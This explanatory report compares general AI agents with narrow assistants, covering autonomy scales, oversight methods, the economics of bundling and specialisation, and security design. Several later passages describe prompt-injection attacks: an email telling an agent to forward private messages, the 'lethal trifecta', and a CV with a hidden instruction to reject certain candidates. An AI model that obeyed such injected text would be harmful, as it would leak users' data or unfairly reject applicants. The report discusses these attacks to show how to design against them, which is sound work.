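# General AI agents and narrow AI assistants: how the market divides and what oversight each needs

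## What general agents and narrow assistants are

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching files, filling in forms or sending email, until it has finished a task. Some companies sell general agents, which are AI products that take open-ended instructions and act across many kinds of tasks and software. Others sell narrow assistants, which are AI products built and permitted by their makers to do one job, such as handling billing complaints, or to serve one profession, such as law, whatever model they use.

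The word "agent" does not distinguish general agents from narrow assistants. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed methods for evaluating agents and found that the term has no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI, which calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition requires the model to direct its own steps and tool use. Neither definition mentions how many kinds of task the system can do, so a bot that only processes refunds could satisfy both.

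### How a product is put together

Most of these products start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many products. On its own, the model only returns text or other output. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four components of a working agent: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools (the services it can use, such as email or a calendar) and an environment (where the agent runs, and which files and systems it can reach).

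In Anthropic's example, its model Claude handles the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. The harness might require the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Without the expense software as a tool, the model could read a receipt but not submit the expense. The same agent also has access to different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

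Engineers have not agreed on what to call the software around a model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "harness" for all of the scaffolding, including the loop that keeps the model running. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. The broad sense is more useful for comparing products. In that sense, a scaffold is all the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

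The scaffold affects how well an agent works as well as what it is allowed to do. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, cites a demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 48.1% on a set of coding tasks when it answered directly and 95.1% when a loop let it revise its work. The second score was higher than that of the newer GPT-4 without the loop. Both models are long out of date, and the gain may not be the same size for current ones. Liu concludes that anyone assessing an agent should assess the model and its scaffold together.

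An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of things it is technically able to do. A maker can therefore put the same model into very different products. In September 2026, Harvey, which sells an assistant to law firms, began offering its customers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Harvey, 2026). Anthropic offers the same model in Claude Cowork, a general agent that works across a user's applications. Harvey uses the model within a system it designed for legal and tax work. The system's software splits a lawyer's request into sub-tasks, picks a model for each, draws on case law and statutes, and assembles an answer.

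The model can also change while the product stays the same. Fin, a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, first generated its answers with versions of GPT and later with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026, Intercom replaced them with its own model, Apex 1.0. Customers were still buying a customer-service agent, so they could have learned little from the model's name about whether the product was general or narrow.

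### Generality and autonomy

Generality is the number of kinds of task a product can handle. It is separate from autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. People often confuse the two because the best-known general agents also work alone for long stretches.

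Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, because it drives without a human at the wheel but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality, because it could translate, advise and write code, but only when someone typed a request. The grades are their judgements, and they say that consistent measurement still needs work. Still, it is hard to dispute that ChatGPT-3.5 is more general and less autonomous than the Waymo car.

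There are current products in all four combinations. Harvey is narrow and ordinarily operates with little autonomy. The company describes it as a "digital associate" that produces first drafts, and tells lawyers to check its output as they would a junior colleague's.

Fin is a narrow agent that runs unattended. Its maker, which renamed itself after the product in May 2026, reports that Fin resolves more than two million customer conversations a week, with an average resolution rate of 76%. VentureBeat describes this rate as the share of customer issues fully resolved without human intervention. These are the company's own figures, but even at a much lower rate, Fin would resolve a very large number of conversations without an employee taking part.

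In ordinary chat, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are general but have little autonomy. They will attempt almost any request, but they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*).

OpenAI's dots are general and highly autonomous. They schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported at their launch in September 2026 that each dot has its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. A dot might find that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request,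 but only once the owner approves.

Neither dimension measures how much damage an agent could do, which also depends on its action space. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. An agent with access to a browser, files and a payment system may be riskier even if it pauses for feedback at every turn. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar point by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

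### The five levels of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and notes that carmakers and regulators use a similar one for self-driving. ARC adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale (L1 to L5), which defines each level by the user's role.

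To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues change only the division of labour. The agent has the same model, tools and computer throughout, and the request is always to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | The whole plan, and every action the agent takes |
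| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then works in parallel on its own share | Either side's work; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks which literature deserves a closer look | Feedback, pauses and requests for changes, often with no direct takeover |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent | Missing credentials, and a yes or no on certain actions |
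| L5 | Observer | Finds its own way round obstacles and delivers a finished report | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

The boundary between L3 and L4 is the least obvious. Before writing a report, an L3 agent may ask the user what it should be like, while an L4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user to confirm it. The user contributes knowledge and preferences at L3, but mostly approves or rejects the agent's choices at L4.

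A product can also operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues place HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, at L1 to L3 while an employee designs an agent and at L5 once a database change triggers the agent.

One weakness of the scale is that its proposed test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues say is separate from autonomy. An evaluator runs the agent with no help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes a set score, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. A better model would need less help and so would get a higher level, even if its designer had changed nothing else.

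The other difficulty is that Feng and colleagues use "user" only for whoever makes the initial request. With Fin, that is the customer who writes in, who can redirect the agent with each message. The business that deployed Fin is responsible for what it does, but its staff might only observe. A level therefore means little unless readers know whether it describes the customer's involvement or the business's.

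### Forms of oversight

Permissions limit what an agent can do before it acts. In Claude's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Liu recommends that organisations grant an agent only the access its task requires. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An email might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An agent without permission to send email cannot do this, even if the model takes the instruction as genuine.

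Testing an agent before release means running it on trial tasks and simulated attacks. This is simplest when a good result is easy to recognise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a document summariser, whose output a tester can compare with summaries written by people. Testing gets harder when an agent's goals involve long plans or trade-offs between competing values.

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions, and Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping at L4. To address this, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, shows the whole plan at the start and asks for approval once. The user then has one decision worth thinking about, but must make it before anyone knows what the agent will run into, though they can still step in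 later.

Live monitoring means a person or program watches the agent at work and can interrupt it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose continuous monitoring with a means of override for highly autonomous agents, and think periodic review may be enough for agents confined to a single automated task. Later review relies on records of what the agent did. Those records can be poor because long-running agents compress their history to fit the model's working memory, and Liu warns that this can leave an auditor unable to reconstruct a session.

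In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer checks the system. Anthropic already has outside specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses. Feng and colleagues propose to go further and have a government agency, nonprofit or company test an agent and certify the highest autonomy level it may operate at. Giving the agent a new tool or environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it.

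The balance among these forms of oversight has to shift with autonomy. At L1 and L2, the user sees most of what happens and catches many errors by taking part. L5 has no approval gates, so oversight depends entirely on permissions, prior testing, monitoring and log audits.

### Models, products and companies

"Will the market converge?" can mean three things, which may have different answers. The first is how many foundation models will remain in wide use. The second is how many distinct products people will buy, which is the question about general agents and narrow assistants. The third is how many companies will sell those products, and in particular whether the developers that train the models will also take over the application layer, the companies that build finished products on top of the models.

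Harvey is one narrow product from one company, but it runs on models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) gives the company's reasons: models have different strengths, work can move to another provider during an outage, and a law firm can have a provider it distrusts switched off. Anthropic does the opposite, using a single model, Fable 5.1, in Claude Cowork, Claude Code, Claude Design and several other products of its own. Making both the model and the finished product is called vertical integration.

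Fin has moved towards it from the opposite direction, as an application company that now has its own model, Apex. VentureBeat's headline calls Apex "post-trained", which normally means further training of an existing model, so Fin may still rely partly on a model developer.

A market could therefore settle on three or four model families and still contain thousands of narrow products. Staufer and colleagues found similar concentration among 30 general-purpose agents, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Both counts matter for oversight because a flaw in a widely used model can reach every product built on it, while permissions and approval gates differ from product to product. The number of companies involved also matters because it affects who can notice a problem. For example, when a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform with an OpenAI model, HubSpot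 cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model.

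## Economic theory: when one general agent replaces many narrow ones

Software companies had to decide whether to sell one product or several long before AI agents existed, and economists have studied that decision for decades. They have found savings both from combining tasks and from keeping them separate. Which savings are larger for agents depends on factors such as running costs, error rates and how much harm a mistake does, so the theories are mainly useful for showing what to measure.

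### Shared costs and shared context

The simplest argument for generality is that a foundation model is expensive to train but can then do many jobs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular use, costs much less. This creates economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve several markets more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek's example is a language model that both plans holidays and checks code for errors.

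These savings do not necessarily favour general products. A specialist such as Harvey, which sells only to lawyers, can pay for access to the same model and benefit from the shared training cost. Economies of scope help explain why few companies train the largest models, but a buyer will prefer one agent to ten only if the product itself has some further advantage.

Shared context could give general agents an advantage. An agent that learns a user's budget and colleagues in one task can use that knowledge in the next, while someone with ten narrow assistants may have to explain the same things to each. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe general agents that keep a single memory of a user's preferences and apply it across markets, for instance to compare offers on competing sites. They add that such agents may lack a specialist's tools and compliance features.

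The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* goes much further. It argues that the leading general models are the best at nearly everything AI can do well, and that whenever a specialised system beats them, the next general model absorbs the innovation within months. Commenters replied that a model still needs the context of a particular job, such as a company's internal documents, and that supplying this context amounts to specialising the model. The post's defenders answered that the context for a job is small, since most people become competent in a new job within three years, and that one system could hold the context for many jobs and switch between them.

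Even if they are right about memory, permission may be a harder obstacle. An employer may not want the agent that reads its payroll to also manage an employee's medical appointments.

### Bundling

A seller can also gain from combining tasks even when doing so saves no costs, because people differ in what they will pay. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (2000) call this "economies of aggregation" in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*.

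Suppose an agent company has two customers and can serve them at no cost to itself. The first values drafting at $18 and scheduling at $4. The second values drafting at $5 and scheduling at $16. If the company sells drafting separately, its best price is $18, which only the first customer will pay. At $5 both would buy, but the company would earn only $10. The best price for scheduling is $16, which only the second customer will pay. The company therefore earns at most $34 by selling the two tasks separately. Together, the tasks are worth $22 to the first customer and $21 to the second, so both will buy a $21 bundle and the company will earn $42.

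The bundle earns more because the customers place very different values on each task but almost the same total value on the pair. If the first customer had both of the higher values ($18 and $16) and the second had both of the lower ones ($5 and $4), the best bundle price would earn $34, the same as separate prices.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) showed in *Bundling Information Goods* that very large bundles can be even more profitable. Their *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods* (2000) illustrates this with 20 digital products, each worth between $0 and $1 to any consumer. All values are equally likely, and how much a consumer values one product is unrelated to how much they value another. If the products are sold separately, the most profitable price is 50 cents each. Half of consumers buy each product at that price, so the seller earns an average of $5 per consumer. But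 few people love all 20 products or dislike all 20, so the whole set is worth close to $10 to most people. About 94% would pay $8 for it, which would earn the seller about $7.50 per consumer.

This result holds only if supplying one more customer costs almost nothing. That is true of a news article, but an agent uses computing power every time it works. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training a model is a high fixed cost, while the cost of operating an agent is mostly variable.

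If providing either task to either of the two customers costs the company c dollars, separate prices earn it 34 − 2c, because it provides each task once. The bundle earns 42 − 4c, because it provides both tasks to both customers. The two are equal when c is $4. Above that, the bundle earns less because the company is spending more than $4 to provide scheduling to someone who values it at $4.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate how high costs can rise before bundling becomes less profitable than selling products separately. When customers' values range evenly from zero to some maximum, the threshold is about 14% of that maximum for two products and about 41% for a very large bundle. If 99% of consumers place no value on each product, the large-bundle threshold falls to 0.41% of the maximum. Professional tools are closer to this last case, since very few people need both a contract reviewer and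 a drug-interaction checker.

Agents differ from the model in that a function costs almost nothing to run if the customer never uses it, which favours the bundle. However, customers who have paid a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, and may request a task that is worth $4 to them and costs the company $6. The company can limit usage or charge per task, but charging per task is a return to separate pricing. Bakos and Brynjolfsson found that low production costs favour bundles, while low distribution and transaction costs favour selling items separately. Agents are relatively expensive to run but cheap to deliver and meter, both of which make bundling less attractive for agents than for news or music. A general agent could still win customers through convenience or shared context, but its pricing advantage would be smaller.

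### Reasons to specialise

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labour. For example, a porter could find steady work in a large town but not in a village. In 1951 George Stigler applied the idea to companies, arguing that as an industry grows, it can support separate firms for functions that each company used to perform for itself.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a narrow assistant justifies its cost. Suppose one costs $2 million a year to build, connect and maintain, and is worth 50 cents more per task to its users than a general agent would be. It needs four million tasks a year to break even. Growth in demand makes that volume easier to reach, and cheaper tools for building agents reduce the volume needed. If general agents improve and the advantage shrinks to 10 cents per task, the narrow assistant needs 20 million tasks a year.

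In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to divide labour and trade with one another. They propose passing credit for a useful result back along the chain of agents that contributed to it. If one agent answers a user with research from a second, which relied on data from a third, all three would receive credit. This would encourage each agent to concentrate on the sub-tasks where it has a comparative advantage, but only if someone can measure what each agent contributed.

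Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small economy along these lines. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from its own step. Agents that run out of money drop out, and new ones, including altered copies of successful agents, replace them.

For questions about company finances, most agents had only one tool, such as a search of company filings. The researchers then tested adding a generalist with all four tools. It did not take over, and specialists often outbid it. The generalist's instructions grew into a long list of general precautions, while the filings agent's became more exact about details such as fiscal periods and filing types.

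Every agent ran on the same model, so the experiment supports specialised instructions and tools but did not test specialised models. The auction rules also make the result harder to interpret. A new agent enters with a fixed bid slightly above the highest rival bid, so it can win a step before it has shown any skill. Weak agents eventually go bankrupt, but the number of auctions an agent wins is only an indirect measure of its quality.

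Private data may give specialists another advantage. Vipra and Korinek note that a healthcare provider already has treatment data it can use to adapt a model, while OpenAI would have to acquire such data to offer healthcare itself. They think this could make it hard for model makers to replace downstream companies entirely. But the provider in this example is a customer of AI companies, and it can open its records to a general agent as easily as to a narrow one. The maker of a narrow assistant is better protected if it has data its customers lack, such as corrections collected from many hospitals.

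A specialist can also connect its product more closely to the software a profession already uses. Shahidi and colleagues associate narrow agents with better integration and with guardrails designed for the field. They also distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from the platform's own agent, which has access to private data and features. The platform may also slow down or restrict outside agents. These advantages help whoever controls the software, whether that is a specialist or the maker of an operating system with a built-in general agent.

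Liability has a similarly mixed effect. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control, so it is hard to assign responsibility when a user gives an agent an instruction as open as "go make $1 million". They suggest that agents working in fields such as law or finance may need specialised training and something like an occupational licence. If each field required its own licence, makers would have less reason to enter all of them, but a large company could spread the cost over more customers than a small specialist could.

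### Bargaining between a model maker and a specialist

Most specialists depend on a model maker that could also become a competitor. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses how the two might divide the revenue from a product. The two first agree on a split. The model maker then decides how much to invest in the general model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in adapting it.

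In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final performance, α₁. The model maker receives a share δ of it and brings the general model to performance α₀. The specialist receives the rest and raises performance from α₀ to α₁. Their profits are:

Model maker: δα₁ − c₀α₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for each company. Because cost rises with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last. Each company invests until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The model maker therefore chooses α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁), so each invests less when its share is smaller.

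Suppose a given improvement costs the specialist half as much as it costs the model maker (c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1), and let one unit of revenue be $240 million. The formulas give these results, with a merged company added for comparison:

| Arrangement | Revenue | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker takes all revenue | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Model maker takes two-thirds | $80 million | $40 million | $20 million |
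| The two companies merge | $180 million | $90 million in total | – |

If the model maker could dictate the terms, it would take two-thirds of the revenue. It would leave the specialist a third because the specialist would otherwise spend nothing on adaptation, and the product would be worse. The specialist can also refuse the deal. That threat is weaker when there are many specialists, because the model maker would lose only one of its markets, whereas with a single specialist it would have no product.

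The merged company earns more because it keeps the full return on every improvement, while two separate companies each keep only part of it and so underinvest. This gives companies a reason to integrate vertically, but only if the merged company can adapt the model as cheaply as the specialist did. A model maker that bought a legal-software company, for example, might not be able to do so if the acquired company's lawyers left.

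Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many possible fields, a specialist will be a contributor, which pays to improve the model for its field; a free-rider, which sells the model as it is; or an abstainer, which stays out. Free-riders are probably the most exposed to general agents, since the model maker could sell the same unmodified capability itself. Laufer and colleagues' bargaining model doesn't include that possibility. If the model maker could credibly threaten to launch a rival product, contributors would also have to accept worse terms.

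### Concentration and the size of firms

Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. High training costs and shortages of computing power, data and skilled staff keep new companies out. They expect strong competition among less capable models. Their figures date from 2023, but the argument still applies as long as the best models remain expensive to train and cheap to copy.

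A few model makers could still supply models to specialist companies in many sectors, but Vipra and Korinek worry that they will extend their power into those sectors, for example by selling below cost. Bundling could help them, because a new company might have to match several services at once. A general agent could then displace a better narrow one, though whether this happens would depend partly on competition authorities.

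Since the 1930s, economists have pointed to the difficulty of coordinating more and more people as a limit on how large companies grow. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may relax this limit because they can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can, in principle, remove any incentive to shirk. Skills that an agent learns in one industry may also carry over to another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which falling coordination costs lead to a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

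Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make it cheaper for companies to deal with each other, by reducing the cost of finding suppliers and of negotiating and enforcing contracts. Companies do some work in-house to avoid those costs, so they might buy more from specialists if the costs fell. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) gives the example of medicine, where several specialists now have to share information about a patient whom one doctor might once have treated alone. An agent that coordinated their separate systems would make specialisation less burdensome. The effect on company size depends on whether AI reduces costs faster inside companies or between them, which is unclear.

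Even if companies become larger, their agents may not become more general. A company active in ten industries could run a hundred narrow agents. In the chain that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the user deals with only one agent, which may rely on several specialists that the user doesn't see. Counting only the products people talk to would therefore make the market appear to be converging on general agents, and would miss the greater specialisation among the agents doing the work.

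### The cost of oversight

An agent's price is only part of its cost if someone has to check its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating tasks falls as computing power gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the results depends on human time and expertise. They think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code became popular first, since a person can check them in seconds. Long tasks whose errors may appear only later are much harder to check.

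A simple model, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how this could affect the choice of agent. Before the user pays for the agent, the net value of a task is:

p·v − (1 − p)(1 − r)·L − c

Here p is the agent's success rate, v is the value of a successful task, L is the loss from an uncaught error, r is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. A caught error does no harm, but the user gets no value from the task.

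Suppose a task is worth $10, an uncaught error costs $2,000, and a $5 review catches 95% of errors. A narrow tool that succeeds 98% of the time produces $9.80 of value on average, loses $2 to uncaught errors and needs $5 of review, which leaves $2.80. A general agent that succeeds 95% of the time produces $9.50, loses $5 to uncaught errors and needs the same review. Its net value is −$0.50, so it would not be worth using even if it were free.

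If an uncaught error costs only $20 and the user skips the review, the narrow tool is worth $9.40 per task and the general agent $8.50. The general agent then becomes the better choice if it saves more than 90 cents per task in price or integration costs.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the agent. It is worthwhile when (1 − p)·r·L is greater than c. With these figures, an error must cost more than about $105 for the general agent and about $263 for the narrow one. Between those amounts, a sensible user would review only the general agent's work.

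The result depends heavily on how many errors review catches. In the $2,000 case, if review caught 98% of the general agent's errors instead of 95%, with no change for the narrow tool, the agent's net value would rise from −$0.50 to $2.50, close to the narrow tool's $2.80. The comparison also assumes that the narrow tool makes fewer mistakes, which controlled tests could check. If the general agent were equally accurate, the narrow tool would need some other advantage, such as easier review or less ability to cause damage.

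Who pays for mistakes also matters. Suppose an error costs $2,000, but the user bears only $20 of it. The user will skip the review and may choose the general agent to save a dollar. Other people will then lose an average of $99 per task. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies may have good private reasons to deploy unverified agents in this way, and recommend liability rules that make companies bear more of the risk. They are also sceptical of using AI to check AI. It could make review much cheaper, but an AI reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent would miss many of its errors.

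### What would count as evidence

The theories make different predictions about what buyers and companies will do:

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context favours general agents | Users get better results when an agent remembers their other tasks | Separate assistants do as well with access to the same files |
| Bundling favours general agents | Flat-price plans that cover many tasks spread as running costs fall | Sellers move to charges per task or sell functions separately |
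| Larger markets support specialists | More small fields gain their own assistants as demand grows | Specialists close or broaden their products whenever general models improve |
| Data and integration protect specialists | Narrow assistants stay ahead when general agents have access to the same records and software | Equal access removes their advantage |
| Model makers share revenue with specialists that adapt models cheaply | Specialists that invest in adaptation stay profitable, while resellers of unmodified models struggle | Model makers take over fields in which specialists had lower adaptation costs |
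| Model makers extend their power downstream | They gain customers through below-cost prices, bundles or restrictions on access | Independent application companies keep their customers although few model makers remain |
| Agents make companies larger and broader | Companies that adopt agents expand into unrelated industries | Those companies buy more work from specialists |
| Oversight costs favour narrow tools for high-stakes work | Buyers choose narrow tools where errors are expensive and general agents where they are cheap | The cost of errors makes no difference to what buyers choose |

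Sales figures from a single year would rarely settle any of these. A successful narrow assistant may have a lasting advantage, or it may have reached its customers before general agents were good enough. Following the same task through several generations of general models would be more informative, because it would show whether buyers still pay extra for the narrow product once the general one has the same data and permissions.

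## Arguments over whether narrow systems are easier to oversee

If human review is as expensive as Catalini and colleagues argue, an agent that is easier to check will be both safer and cheaper to use. Many researchers expect narrow systems to be easier to check. Some of their reasons concern generality and others autonomy.

### Bounded services and autonomous agents

Writers on AI risk have often imagined advanced AI as a single agent that can do anything, improves itself and pursues long-term goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could supply the same abilities. Each service has a set task, limited resources and limited time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*.

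Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem. None of these jobs requires every ability an AI system could have. People will keep wanting new services, but developing a service is also a job, and AI can do more and more of the steps, such as design, testing and upgrades. Another service could coordinate the rest and give the user a single point of contact. Together, the services could do anything an all-purpose agent could, so Drexler sees little practical reason to put every ability into one agent that also rewrites itself.

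He thinks the collection would be easier to control. Developers could test each component separately and reuse the reliable ones. They could limit the information each component receives and keeps. Independent systems could also check each other's work for faults.

A service can know about things outside its task. Drexler's example is a translation system, which would translate better if it knew history, chemistry and psychology but would still only turn one text into another. However, Drexler imagined a system optimised only for translation, whereas today's narrow assistants are often general models limited by the scaffold around them.

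In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition favours "agent AIs", which act for themselves, over "tool AIs", which give people information and leave the action to them, partly because people slow a process down. If an agent takes ten minutes to do a job and a person takes another ten to check it, making the agent ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, but no further improvement can bring it below ten. As the agent gets faster, its owner therefore gets a proportionally larger speedup from removing the check.

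Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a hard problem, learns more from the same resources. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also always choose to only give advice, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

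Most of these premises concern only one of the two dimensions:

| Premise | Made by | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No single service needs every ability | Drexler | Generality |
| Developers can test separate components more easily than one large system | Drexler | Generality |
| A system with a bounded task has no need for open-ended goals | Drexler | Mainly autonomy |
| People have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less | Drexler | Autonomy |
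| Waiting for a person makes a system slower and less competitive | Gwern | Autonomy |
| Systems learn more when they choose their own actions | Gwern | Autonomy |

The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. Gwern's example of a system that can't wait for people is a high-frequency trading program, which does one job. Drexler expects some services to be agents, and accepts that competition may push people to hand over fast tactical decisions. A market full of narrow, unattended agents like Fin would fit both accounts. Drexler and Gwern disagree more sharply about whether people will keep making the important decisions.

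Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, an AI system that separates acceptable actions from risky ones, approves or blocks each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, similarly says that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their engineers intend.

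Foundation models have also weakened part of Drexler's case, because services that share a model are less independent than the separate systems he hoped would check each other. And if his coordinating service can call on every other service, supervising it poses much the same problem as supervising a general agent. Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

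Gwern points out that an agent can always act as a tool. Similarly, a general agent can do a narrow assistant's job by ignoring its other tools, so it need not be any worse at that job. But its supervisor has to consider everything it could do, including actions it rarely takes.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The most concrete argument for narrow systems comes from computer security. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

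Prompt injection works because a model receives its owner's instructions and an attacker's message as one sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish between them. An email assistant might therefore forward its owner's password-reset emails to an attacker who asks for them. The attack fails if the assistant can't read the private emails, never sees messages from strangers or can't send data out by any route, including emails, web addresses it visits and images it loads. Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen commercial products.

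General agents tend to acquire all three abilities because their users keep connecting more tools, which may come from three different makers, none of whom knows about the other two. But the email assistant in this example also has all three, even though it is narrow. A narrow job lets the designer leave one of them out, and it is safer only if the designer does so.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

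- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

The rule lets designers choose which capability to give up. A programming agent that works inside a company's own systems can use private data and take actions if the company filters out material from unknown sources. A research agent can browse the web and fill in forms if it runs in an isolated browser with no access to the user's accounts. A travel assistant can read websites and hold a customer's details, but must ask before it books anything. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example,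 it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

Asking a person for approval is the weakest of these protections. Meta notes that some background agents can't easily wait for approval. Users may also approve requests without checking them. To test this, Anthropic replaced one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a low refusal rate. The problem matters most for general agents, because they are the most likely to need all three properties and so to depend on approval.

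OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that restricts a general product, ChatGPT, by limiting its connections to the outside world. The setting turns off agent mode and deep research, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. ChatGPT can still discuss any subject but can do much less. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong, and some apps may still allow data to leave.

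Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outward connection is usually the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also prefers fixed restrictions to AI-based filters, which an attacker may be able to fool. Lockdown Mode suggests that a company can offer this protection without selling a separate narrow product, though the user loses many of the features that made the product a general agent.

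### Designing an agent around one job

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. It argues that application-specific agents can offer such guarantees if they are designed so that untrusted content, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this and applies them to ten kinds of agent.

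One example is an agent that screens job applications. Suppose an employer receives 200 CVs and asks for the five best candidates. In the simplest design, a model reads all the CVs together. One applicant has hidden an instruction in white text to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. The model may follow it and reject several good candidates.

The "map-reduce" pattern prevents this by dividing the work:

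1. The main model draws up criteria from the job advertisement, such as years of experience and a relevant degree, without seeing any CVs.
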